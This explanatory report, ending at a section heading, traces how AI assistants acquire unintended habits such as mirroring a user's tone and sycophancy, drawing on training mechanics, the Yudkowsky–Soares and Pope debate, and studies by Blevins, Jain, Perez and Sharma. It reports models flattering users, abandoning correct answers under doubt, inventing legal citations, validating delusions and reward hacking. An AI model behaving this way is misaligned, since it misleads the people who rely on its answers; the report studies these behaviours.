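# How AI systems acquire drives no one trained for: tone mirroring and sycophancy

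## What training does and what is meant by a drive

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants built on such models. Their developers trained the models further so that the continuation reads as a helpful answer to the user's message.

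AI assistants have habits that their developers mostly did not plan. They match the user's wording, length, tone or viewpoint, which is called mirroring. They also affirm or praise the user more than the facts or sound judgment support, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers have tried to remove some of these habits, with mixed results. Saying that no one trained for such a habit means only that no one intended it. In most cases training did reward the habit or fit the model to it, so any explanation has to begin with what the stages of training do.

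### From predicted text to an assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that its program uses to turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights, and before training they are more or less random. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large body of writing. A formula called the loss scores each prediction, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 20 per cent, the loss is 1.61; at 50 per cent it is 0.69, and at 100 per cent it is zero.

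A procedure called gradient descent then lowers the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). For each batch of tokens, the procedure calculates how much a slight change to each weight would improve or worsen the predictions. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that improves them and goes on to the next batch.

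People choose the training text and write the loss function and the rule for updating the weights, but nobody specifies what the weights come to store. In an October 2025 interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares said such systems are grown rather than crafted, so when one misbehaves, engineers have no line of code to find and correct. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each token, though billions in parallel. In what they call a wild guess, Soares and Yudkowsky picture it as an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns that overlap and interact, though they add that this picture fits the models of 2025 less well. If it is even roughly right, a habit such as matching another speaker's tone could be one of many stored patterns, with no plan behind it.

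Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a legal brief, a poem or a quarrel but has no particular leaning towards being useful. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it one. People write examples of good responses, and gradient descent adjusts the same weights until the model imitates them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), concluded that someone who asks an AI a question is really consulting a "mashup spirit of its average data labeler". The examples don't specify which of their features matter. An accurate, courteous response that opens by praising the question teaches all three features together, without indicating that accuracy is the goal.

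Next, developers collect judgments. The model produces two responses to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model gives each response a score. In the usual version, if responses A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead means 88 per cent. Only the reward model's weights change at this stage. The data record which response a person picked but not why. The person may have picked it because it was correct, longer or kind.

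In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that highly scored responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the assistant's responses drift far from what it would have written before this stage. Within that limit, no one specifies how the assistant should earn its score. Greenberg recalls game-playing programs that were supposed to collect points in a race and went in circles, exploiting a glitch that gave them points. Engineers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

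Human ratings are now only one source of reward. Developers also reinforce long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers to mathematical problems, and they use AI models to grade responses against written principles. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, estimates that pretraining and these newer methods use most of the computing power in training, with RLHF far behind. Explaining sycophancy only in terms of human raters may therefore miss part of the cause.

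Unlike training, a system prompt does not change the model's weights. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before a conversation. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reproduces two system prompts that OpenAI wrote for its model GPT-4o in April 2025. In the first, OpenAI told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. In the second, written three days later, it told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Mirroring under the first prompt was at least partly obedience, so it is poor evidence of a habit that no one requested. A developer cannot specify in a system prompt how far its instructions will override the tendencies already in the weights.

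### What counts as a drive

In this report, a drive is a lasting tendency of a model to produce a certain kind of output, including when no one asked for it. The word doesn't imply feelings or conscious wishes. Quintin Pope, a researcher in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), writes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that predicting text is something language models do, not something they want, much as water runs downhill without digging out a lakebed to get lower. A lasting tendency counts as a drive here whether or not the model wants anything.

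A drive can also be welcome. Harms counts ChatGPT's refusal to recite copyrighted song lyrics as a drive, even though OpenAI wanted it to refuse. His other examples include ending a response with a question, assuming that the current year is the year of training, and telling people what they want to hear.

This definition is so broad that almost any regularity in a model's output could count as a drive. To judge the cases more strictly, this report uses three working criteria of its own, which are not established in the research literature.

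- The behaviour appears where training did not reward it. If developers reward warmth towards grieving users and the model then becomes effusive about spreadsheets, the warmth has spread beyond its source.
- The behaviour survives instructions against it, whether they come from the developer's system prompt or from the user.
- The behaviour wins against the stated task, so that the user gets a worse answer to the question than the model could have given.

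Invented case law is a good test case for the marks of a drive. Lawyers who ask a chatbot for a legal brief sometimes receive citations of cases that do not exist. Soares told Greenberg that this had gone on for years, even where users insisted that the model say "I don't know" when it did not know. So the behaviour persists despite instructions, and it plainly defeats the task. Whether it appears where training did not reward it is harder to say. Soares's most obvious guess was that it is left over from pretraining. Real briefs contain citations and hardly ever the words "I don't know", so an invented citation is closer to the predicted text than an admission of ignorance. If he is right, pretraining favoured the habit directly, but he stressed that nobody can yet identify the mechanism from the weights.

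The example also shows that the hardest mark to establish will be what training rewarded. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check whether a behaviour persists despite an instruction to stop, but finding out what was rewarded requires the training data or the reward model, and companies seldom publish either. Experiments in which researchers do the training themselves are therefore especially valuable evidence.

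### The argument from proxies

Yudkowsky and Soares think training normally produces unintended drives, and a chapter of their book is titled "You don't get what you train for." In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, they write that developers instead get "brittle proxies" of the goal, tendencies that coincide with it under training conditions but diverge from it under other conditions.

The core of the argument does not depend on biology. Harms quotes a passage from the book's online material about an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might have acquired a preference for smooth, regular arm movements, for approving looks from its owner, or for bright colours; most likely it has a mixture. Each of these preferences produces a red barn, and the training signal depends only on the barn. Gradient descent has no access to what the owner intended, so it will keep whichever mixture it happened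 to reach. In a different setting, the AI's behaviour will depend on that mixture.

They see evolution as a case where this has already happened. Natural selection favoured genes that were passed on. Among other things, it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat well as long as such food was scarce. After people invented biscuits and crisps, the same taste no longer reliably led them to eat well. They also invented contraception, which lets them satisfy desires that selection had favoured without reproducing. Soares told Greenberg that an observer of early humans would have noticed very little wrong, except perhaps how much they liked honeycomb.

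Greenberg argued to Soares that each model from GPT-3 to GPT-5 had been easier to control than the last. Soares replied that two theories predict this record. Developers may be learning to instil the right aims, or the models may have odd drives that overlap with the right aims during training. Good behaviour in ordinary use fits both theories, so one has to look at edge cases, where their predictions differ. This is why so much of the argument is about flattery, a minor vice by most standards. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to conclude that superhuman AI built by present methods would kill everyone, but the claim about proxies can be judged separately from that conclusion.

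### The objection to evolution as a model of training

Pope's *My objections* is the most damaging published reply to the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, because it disputes the mechanism and not just the tone. It argues that every learning system has three levels. One configures the learning process (the genome in humans, the training code in AI), one stores what has been learned (the connections between neurons in humans, the weights in AI), and one applies it to the current situation (momentary activity in both). Evolution acts on the genome and has almost no direct control over what a person learns, including their values, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts what is stored.

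*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares learning within a lifetime to evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. When the person dies, everything they learned is lost except what culture passes on, and evolution takes one small step. Pope therefore thinks that people today are the product of a new training run on different data, not early humans moved from training into a new environment. In his view, a difference between two training runs is little evidence of how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

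When a person eats ice cream, innate reward circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. On Pope's account, the learning has worked as expected, because eating ice cream is exactly what was rewarded. He concludes that developers should not reward their AIs for bad actions. He concedes that this is not easy, since the creators of modern systems often don't know exactly what their reward functions reward.

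*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) builds on this point by comparing gradient descent with upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and so "You do get what you train for." Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work their critics call dangerous, so they have a stake in the answer, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training with dog breeding instead. A breeder chooses both the dogs' surroundings and the traits to favour, as a developer chooses data and rewards, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

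Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent, accept that the processes differ but argue that the difference makes matters worse. Everything the genome encodes about building a brain had to fit into some 3 billion DNA bases, about 750 megabytes, and that limit favours simple solutions. *Deep Differences* suggests that genuine friendliness was a simple way to make an organism that looked friendly. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce a system that looks friendly but isn't. Pope had already disputed the premise. He sees no particular reason to expect one process to favour simplicity more than the other, and notes that gradient descent also strongly favours it. The exchange ends there, and neither side offers measurements of friendliness in particular.

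Harms instead points out that the barn argument never mentions evolution and would hold even if the comparison failed. He also thinks the analogy is closer than critics allow, since no part of the loss selects directly for moral behaviour and RLHF contains several layers of proxies. He grants that human designers, unlike evolution, can foresee new situations and train for them, but he doubts that the companies are doing so.

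Pope seems to be right that the evolution of human appetites tells us little about how far a trained model will stray. But his account is less reassuring than it may appear. He says people like ice cream because a reward circuit responded to sugar and fat instead of nourishment. A reward model that responds to agreement instead of accuracy would produce a sycophant in the same way, even if the learning process worked perfectly. "Do not reward bad actions" is sound advice for developers who know what their reward model rewards, but Pope himself says they often don't.

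The opposing theory also has a weakness. Besides brittle proxies, *AI-Induced Psychosis* allows for "some other more complex separation" between the training target and the resulting drives. Nearly any mismatch would then confirm the theory, which lends some force to Barnett and colleagues' complaint that it cannot be tested. They add that the misconduct Yudkowsky and Soares cite, including sycophancy, is recognisably human, not alien. That is surely true of flattery, but it does not settle whether anyone intended the flattery or what in training produced it.

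### Two explanations for an unwanted behaviour

For any single case, then, the useful question is a narrow one, and it has two main candidate answers.

According to the reward explanation, the reward itself favoured the unwanted behaviour, though developers didn't intend it to. Raters slightly preferred agreeable responses, the reward model learned that preference, and RLHF made agreement more common. This happens whenever agreement and reward are related in a particular way, which can be stated exactly as a covariance. *Selective breeding* explains chatbots that validate users' delusions this way, attributing the behaviour to the objective of making users enjoy the conversation. Habits from pretraining can have the same structure, with the loss in place of the reward. The remedy is to change what training favours.

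According to the ambiguity explanation, the training data fitted several tendencies equally well, and the model learned one that nobody intended. Soares gave Greenberg an example. Suppose that a model is reinforced whenever users give it a thumbs-up, and that none of those users is at risk of losing touch with reality. Helping users and flattering them may then earn similar scores. If flattery is easier to learn, the model may learn that instead, and nothing will look wrong until it talks to someone whom flattery harms. Developers would then need new conversations in which flattering the user doesn't help them, because correcting the scores on the old ones would not be enough.

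The explanations are worth separating because they lead to different expectations. A researcher with access to the reward model can give it pairs of equally accurate responses, one flattering and one plain. If the flattering response consistently scores higher, that supports the reward explanation. If the scores are level or favour the plain response, and the assistant still flatters, the habit must have come from somewhere else, and ambiguity becomes the more likely explanation. Behaviour that appears in situations unlike any in training also supports ambiguity, which is why that mark comes first in the list above.

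Real cases can be hard to classify. Greenberg suggested to Soares that a model that feeds a user's psychosis might be doing what it was asked to do, which is to get a good score from the user. Soares called this "a bit of a blurry line". He said that if the data suggest more flattery is better, the model has in a sense been told to flatter, and that a model in use has the opportunity for far more flattery than its training contained. His impression across the cases was that models have shallow drives for proxies of the training target. He was reasoning from a hypothetical set of raters rather than examining a real one, so his remarks describe a possibility and do not measure how often it occurs.

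A habit can come partly from the reward and partly from how the model generalised. For example, training may reward mild flattery of contented users but never score a conversation in which the model flatters someone in distress to an extreme. If the model later does this, the reward explains why it flatters at all, but the extent of the flattery depends on how the model generalised.

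## Mirroring the user's tone and style

Mirroring probably has a simpler origin than flattery, because a model can learn it without human ratings. A person who types in lower case without full stops usually keeps typing that way, and a letter that opens formally tends to close formally. A model predicts such text more accurately if it continues the earlier style, and pretraining trains the model to predict text accurately.

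### Why prediction favours copying

A model can learn to continue a style without anyone rewarding friendly replies or labelling styles, because earlier messages help predict later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers choose "u" over "you" 1 per cent of the time overall, but 60 per cent of the time once "u" has appeared in the conversation. A model that ignored the earlier messages would give "u" a probability of 1 per cent everywhere, and its average loss on this choice would be about 2.77 in conversations where "u" had already appeared. A model that used the earlier messages would give "u" a probability of 60 per cent there, for an average loss of about 0.67. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights towards the second model. The same reasoning applies to sentence length, swearing, exclamation marks and technical vocabulary.

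Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic measured the general effect in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by comparing models' loss on the 500th token of a text with their loss on the 50th. The language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, yet the models kept getting better at prediction as the text grew longer.

The same researchers traced part of this improvement to a copying mechanism. Attention heads are components of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and two heads in different layers can work as a pair. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, uses those records to find what followed the current token when it last appeared, and raises the probability of the same continuation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025)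 gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. When "Michael" comes up again, the pair makes "Jordan" more likely than "Jackson" or "Faraday". The mechanism works even on random sequences of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

Olsson and her co-workers studied 34 models and found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as the models suddenly get better at using context. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of that improvement disappeared, but for large models they had only correlations. They also hypothesized that similar heads might match tokens that are merely alike, which would come closer to copying a style.

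Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later complicated this account in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They disabled heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion weights and found that a different kind of head from induction heads contributes most when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. In all but the smaller models, induction heads still mattered more for reducing loss over the course of a text, but the margin shrank as models grew. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, the mechanism in larger models is more complex but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

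All these experiments used repeated tokens and small tasks, not slang or tone. They show that a network trained only to predict text acquires general machinery for copying. It is reasonable to guess that the same machinery makes a chatbot sound like its user, but the experiments did not test this.

### Models and people in the same conversations

People mirror each other too. Linguists call this habit accommodation and the resulting similarity linguistic convergence. A chatbot that picks up some of its user's style may be doing no more than a person would, so a fair test has to compare chatbots with people.

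Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, made the comparison by putting models into conversations that people had written. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Meta's Llama 3, for sixteen models in total. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow instructions as an assistant. The conversations came from three English collections, which contain everyday exchanges written by learners of English (DailyDialog), dialogue from film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR.

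Each model received at least the first five turns of a conversation, then wrote the second speaker's turns from the sixth turn to the end. It was instructed only to continue the conversation based on the context, and the prompt didn't mention style. The researchers compared each reply with the message just before it, and did the same for two baselines. The human baseline was the original speaker's turn at that point. The random baseline was a turn from another conversation in the same collection, which shows how similar unrelated messages are by chance.

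They measured four kinds of similarity. One was similarity in length, which they calculated as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two messages. Two messages of equal length score 1, and the score falls as the reply gets longer or shorter than the user's message. If a user writes 12 words, a 10-word reply scores 0.91 (1 − 2/22), a 60-word reply scores 0.33 (1 − 48/72), and a two-word reply scores 0.29 (1 − 10/14).

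The researchers applied the same formula to the frequency of function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, which people use mostly without thinking. They also counted how often a reply repeated proper nouns from the previous message. The last measure, token novelty, is the share of words in the reply that were not in the previous message. Lower novelty means more convergence.

Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 cases. The models converged significantly more than the random baseline in 81 per cent of cases on length, 85 per cent on token novelty and all cases on proper nouns. On function words, their average score was above random in 44 of the 48 cases. They often converged more than the people they had replaced, significantly overshooting the human baseline in 62.5 per cent of cases on length (30 of 48) and 79.2 per cent on token novelty (38 of 48). Overshooting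 was less common for proper nouns, at 35.4 per cent, and ranged from about 10 to 56 per cent across individual classes of function words.

The length result needs some caution because the researchers cut replies off at 40 tokens, so none of their models could have written the 60-word reply in the example. In a radio interview, a short question often gets a long answer, which scores badly for similarity. A model that has to stop after 40 tokens will look more convergent than the guest for that reason alone. The published results also probably contain an error, because the appendix prints the same length scores, to five decimal places, for all sixteen models on both the film scripts and the radio interviews. Every model beats the human score for radio in the printed figures, so a correction could change the total considerably.

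The finding on token novelty, the share of words in a turn that are new relative to the previous message, is firmer. In DailyDialog, novelty was 78.9 per cent for a random turn and 75.7 per cent for the turn the human speaker wrote, so people reused words about three percentage points more than chance. The base models' novelty was between 65.7 and 68.7 per cent, ten to thirteen points below chance. Some of the models' reuse may be clumsy repetition rather than adaptation, since the measure cannot separate the two.

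A model can appear to mirror function words because it uses some of them less often than people do. In one conversation, a customer said "I will take ten," and the human speaker, apparently a florist, offered to add "some" baby's breath. Given the same message, the largest Llama base model asked whether the customer wanted the flowers delivered. Neither the customer's message nor the model's reply contained a quantifier (a word such as "some" or "many"), so they counted as similar. Blevins and colleagues found that this model underused quantifiers at similar rates whether or not the previous message contained one. At least part of its overshoot in matching quantifiers therefore comes from using fewer of them overall.

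### Base models mirror more than assistants

Base models generally converged more than tuned ones, which is the most direct evidence here about where the habit comes from. In DailyDialog, novelty for the instruction-tuned models was between 69.6 and 76.1 per cent, and the three largest tuned Gemma models were statistically indistinguishable from people. A base model has not gone through RLHF, so human ratings cannot have taught it to mirror. In these two families, assistant training seems on balance to have weakened a tendency the base models already had.

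Proper nouns are the exception. In DailyDialog, the human speakers had a 1.5 per cent overlap with the names in the previous message, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 per cent for the base models and 3.7 to 6.7 per cent for the tuned models. The tuned models also repeated more names than the humans did in the film dialogue, but not in the radio interviews, where the human overlap was already about 26 per cent. Blevins and colleagues think different training objectives probably explain the differences between base and tuned models. They suggest that fine-tuning encourages a model to introduce new information, which would explain the higher novelty but doesn't obviously explain the repeated names. Perhaps the example responses used in fine-tuning often restate the subject of the question, but the study did not examine any fine-tuning data.

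The researchers propose that pretraining causes the mirroring itself. Models train on complete documents, many of which have a single author and keep one style throughout. This would explain both why models mirror and why they overshoot. A conversation has two authors with separate habits, and a model that has learned mostly from single-author text will tend to make the second speaker too much like the first. The explanation fits the difference between base and tuned models, but it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different proportions of dialogue and single-author text, then comparing how much they mirror.

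The researchers also compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. People resemble themselves more than they resemble the person they are talking to, so a human turn's similarity to earlier turns rises and falls as the speakers alternate. On most measures, the models' replies showed the same pattern, which suggests that a model taking over the second speaker's part picks up that speaker's style as well as the other's. In an ordinary chat, the assistant's earlier turns are the model's own, which may give it a style to keep to, though the study did not examine such chats.

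### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Film dialogue and radio interviews are unlike requests to a chatbot for practical help, so Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who had agreed to share them. She took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, each with two to ten exchanges. She compared these with two collections of English conversations between people, DailyDialog again and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

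The measure had to separate the user's influence on ChatGPT from ChatGPT's influence on the user, which a symmetric formula cannot do. Blevins took the probability that a reply contains a feature when the user's previous message contained it, and subtracted the probability that any reply contains it. If half of ChatGPT's replies contained a negation such as "not", but 71 per cent did when the user had just used one, the score for negations would be 0.21, close to the value she found in English.

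In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 across all classes of function words, and its users averaged 0.035. On a list of 100 common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. People talking to other people scored between 0.020 and 0.036 on function words and between 0.103 and 0.132 on nouns. Users therefore adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to a person, while ChatGPT adapted to them far more. In all eight languages, ChatGPT's average was roughly two to three times the user's on function words and three to four times on nouns.

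The noun scores are more dramatic, but they are weaker evidence about style. If someone asks why a function returns an error, a useful answer will almost certainly contain "function" and "error". Blevins tried to keep to nouns that have a synonym, so that each would represent a choice of wording, but her list still includes "code", "student" and "market". The function words are better evidence, and they show a difference of about three percentage points. Length may also inflate both scores, and Blevins reports no adjustment for it. Long messages contain more of everything, so if they also get long replies, the two will share features without any adaptation.

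The mirroring didn't build up consistently over the conversations. Ten of the 32 trends were statistically significant, and those ten included both increases and decreases. ChatGPT responded to the style of the latest message about as strongly early in a conversation as later. Blevins points out that a steady rate of adaptation can still bring two speakers' styles closer together over time.

These conversations used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Chen and colleagues, whose work Blevins cites, found a similar imbalance in 1,319 English conversations with the later GPT-4o. All three models had been through assistant training, so the results show that a good deal of the mirroring remains after that training, but not how much of it came from pretraining.

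### Style, viewpoint and agreement

The evidence so far concerns wording, but mirroring can also extend to a user's viewpoint. Both are distinct from agreement. A tenant might write, "landlord kept my deposit, thats illegal right". A model copies the tenant's style if it answers in one short, casual line. It adopts the tenant's viewpoint if it explains deposit law entirely from the tenant's side. It agrees if it confirms that the landlord broke the law, and that agreement is sycophantic if the lease and the law allowed the landlord to keep the deposit. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the reply "nah, he can keep it if you broke the lease" copies the tenant's style but rejects the claim.

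Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured agreement with a user separately from taking on the user's viewpoint. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, called the second behavior "perspective mimesis". The later version calls it "perspective sycophancy" and defines it as excessive mirroring of a user's perspective. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges put their everyday questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini. They asked an average of 90 questions each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context and observed how the models' answers to new questions changed.

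To test whether the models mirrored users' viewpoints, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, taxes and immigration. Every student saw pairs of explanations, one written with their own conversation as context and one without, and rated how close each was to their political views on a scale from 1 to 4. Context alone made no significant difference; the effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. To measure this, the researchers had each model guess the student's views and asked the student to grade the guess. When the guess was very accurate, the explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model declined to guess.

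That is a modest shift on a four-point scale, and it rests on a small group of students. It is also a correlation, and students who had discussed politics with the chatbot may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, no one had told the models to adapt to the reader's politics. The pretraining account would predict such a shift, because a document that reveals its author's politics early usually keeps to them. Human ratings could also have produced it, and the researchers did not test base models, which might have helped distinguish the two explanations.

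The results for agreement were different. Jain and colleagues wrote ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the responses and matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time. As context, the researchers supplied either the student's full conversation or a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the conversation.

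| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with the user's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |

The researchers also tested a context of unrelated synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user. Agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. A model can't mirror a person it has no information about, so this part of the increase must have another cause. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

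Viewpoint mirroring depended on information about the user, while agreement sometimes rose without any. Jain and colleagues think this suggests that the two are distinct phenomena, though they want more evidence. If they are right, fixing one may not fix the other. Neither the conversations nor the profiles significantly changed how often GPT-5.1 agreed with the user, which is encouraging, but it still endorsed the user in 41 per cent of responses without any context.

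Jain worries most about long-term use. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, he warned that people who outsource their thinking to a model may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". The experiment measured individual answers and did not track people's opinions, so his concern is plausible but not yet established.

### Did anyone ask for mirroring?

Nobody at Google or Meta trained base models like Gemma or Llama to imitate the person they were talking to, at least not intentionally. The pretraining loss favoured mirroring anyway, as the "u" example shows, so mirroring fits the reward explanation.

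The further training that turns language models into assistants reduced the copying of words in Gemma and Llama but increased the repetition of names. Developers also request some of the mirroring, as OpenAI did with its "vibe" instruction to GPT-4o. The memory profiles in Jain's experiment likewise came with a prompt to personalise the response, and the researchers suspect that this instruction affected agreement more than the conversations did. Users who notice a commercial chatbot echoing them can't tell from the outside whether it was instructed to do so.

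How strong the habit is remains unclear, because neither of Blevins's studies tested whether a model stops mirroring when told to. A researcher could instruct a model to write in plain, formal English whatever the user's style, then calculate the same convergence scores. If the scores fell to the human level, mirroring would be more of a default setting than a drive in the strict sense. If they stayed high, mirroring would pass the test of surviving instructions, but it would do less well on the test of appearing where training did not reward it, because pretraining rewards continuing a style.

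### When mirroring helps

Much of this behaviour is useful. People want replies in their own language and at their own technical level, and someone who calls a thing a "folder" may be confused by an answer about a "directory". An email drafted in the user's name should sound like the user. Blevins and colleagues cite earlier research in which an appropriate style made conversations with chatbots more successful. Jain and colleagues say some mirroring of perspective may be good in personal advice, where a person wants to feel understood, but they consider it inappropriate in political discussion.

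Mirroring becomes a problem when the style of a question affects the substance of the answer. A six-word reply to "can i take ibuprofen w warfarin" would match the question's length. But ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, and a safe answer has to explain that and suggest asking a doctor or pharmacist about alternatives. A familiar tone could also make a poor answer more persuasive. Blevins and colleagues expect users to trust models more if the models adapt to their style as people do, even on tasks where the models are unreliable.

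As a sensible limit, Jain and colleagues propose that the answer to a clear factual question should not change in meaning with the context. Users can check this by asking about the two drugs once in slang and once in formal prose, in separate conversations. The wording may differ, but both replies should include the warning about bleeding.

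## How human ratings favour agreement and flattery

Pretraining may explain why a model copies a user's tone, but its agreement with the user may also come from the human ratings used in RLHF. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether people choose agreeable answers too often, and whether training turns a slight preference for them into a strong tendency to agree.

### Early tests and the kinds of sycophancy

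Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large test of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each prompt contained a short biography in which an invented user revealed their views, followed by a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The researchers counted how often the model picked the answer that matched the user's views. Larger models did so more often, and the largest, with 52 billion weights, sided with the user more than 90 per cent of the time on philosophy and language-processing research.

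RLHF contributed surprisingly little to the models' sycophancy. Their rate was already high before any reinforcement learning, and a thousand steps of it barely changed that, even though the reward model gave agreement higher scores. This seems to point to pretraining, but the starting models may not have been pure base models, because Anthropic's recipe at the time included fine-tuning a model to behave as if it had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only 53 to 57 per cent of the time on the language-research questions, where guessing would give 50, and the larger models agreed no more often than the smaller ones. Pretraining therefore does not always make larger models more sycophantic.

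Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from invented biographies to requests that people might really make. They tested five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) for four kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy: the assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less if the user disliked it.
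- "Are you sure?" sycophancy: they abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 conceded a mistake it had not made on 98 per cent of questions.
- Answer sycophancy: they answered less accurately after the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Llama 2 did worst, with accuracy falling by up to 27 per cent.
- Mimicry sycophancy: when the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often analysed it under the wrong name, although they could identify the real author when asked.

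Most of these tests have a right answer to compare with. Personal advice seldom does, and a model can flatter people without endorsing any false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they wrote.

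Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also classify sycophancy by how it appears in a response. The response may agree openly, leave out a relevant objection, hedge until it amounts to agreement, or match a level of certainty that the evidence does not justify. Tests that check only for open agreement will miss much of this.

### What raters and reward models preferred

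To find out whether raters had encouraged these habits, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a person chose the response, other things being equal.

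Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was not large, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped. A statistical model using all 23 features correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion weights, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 per cent, so the features probably left out little that would have improved the predictions.

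Next the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user with ones that corrected them. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Although this figure is quoted most often, it comes from the least fair comparison, because the bare corrections didn't explain the error. When the correction did explain it, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45 per cent of the time.

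People made similar choices. They mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters had no means of checking facts, and none of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so they had no vanity at stake. Their mistakes show how a well-written falsehood can win approval from someone who doesn't know better, and collecting more ratings of the same sort would not fix that.

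Optimising against such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights, the assistant writes N responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Doing this with the Claude 2 reward model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. A reward model that strongly penalised flattery should have removed it during training, but this one did not.

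### When the user is right

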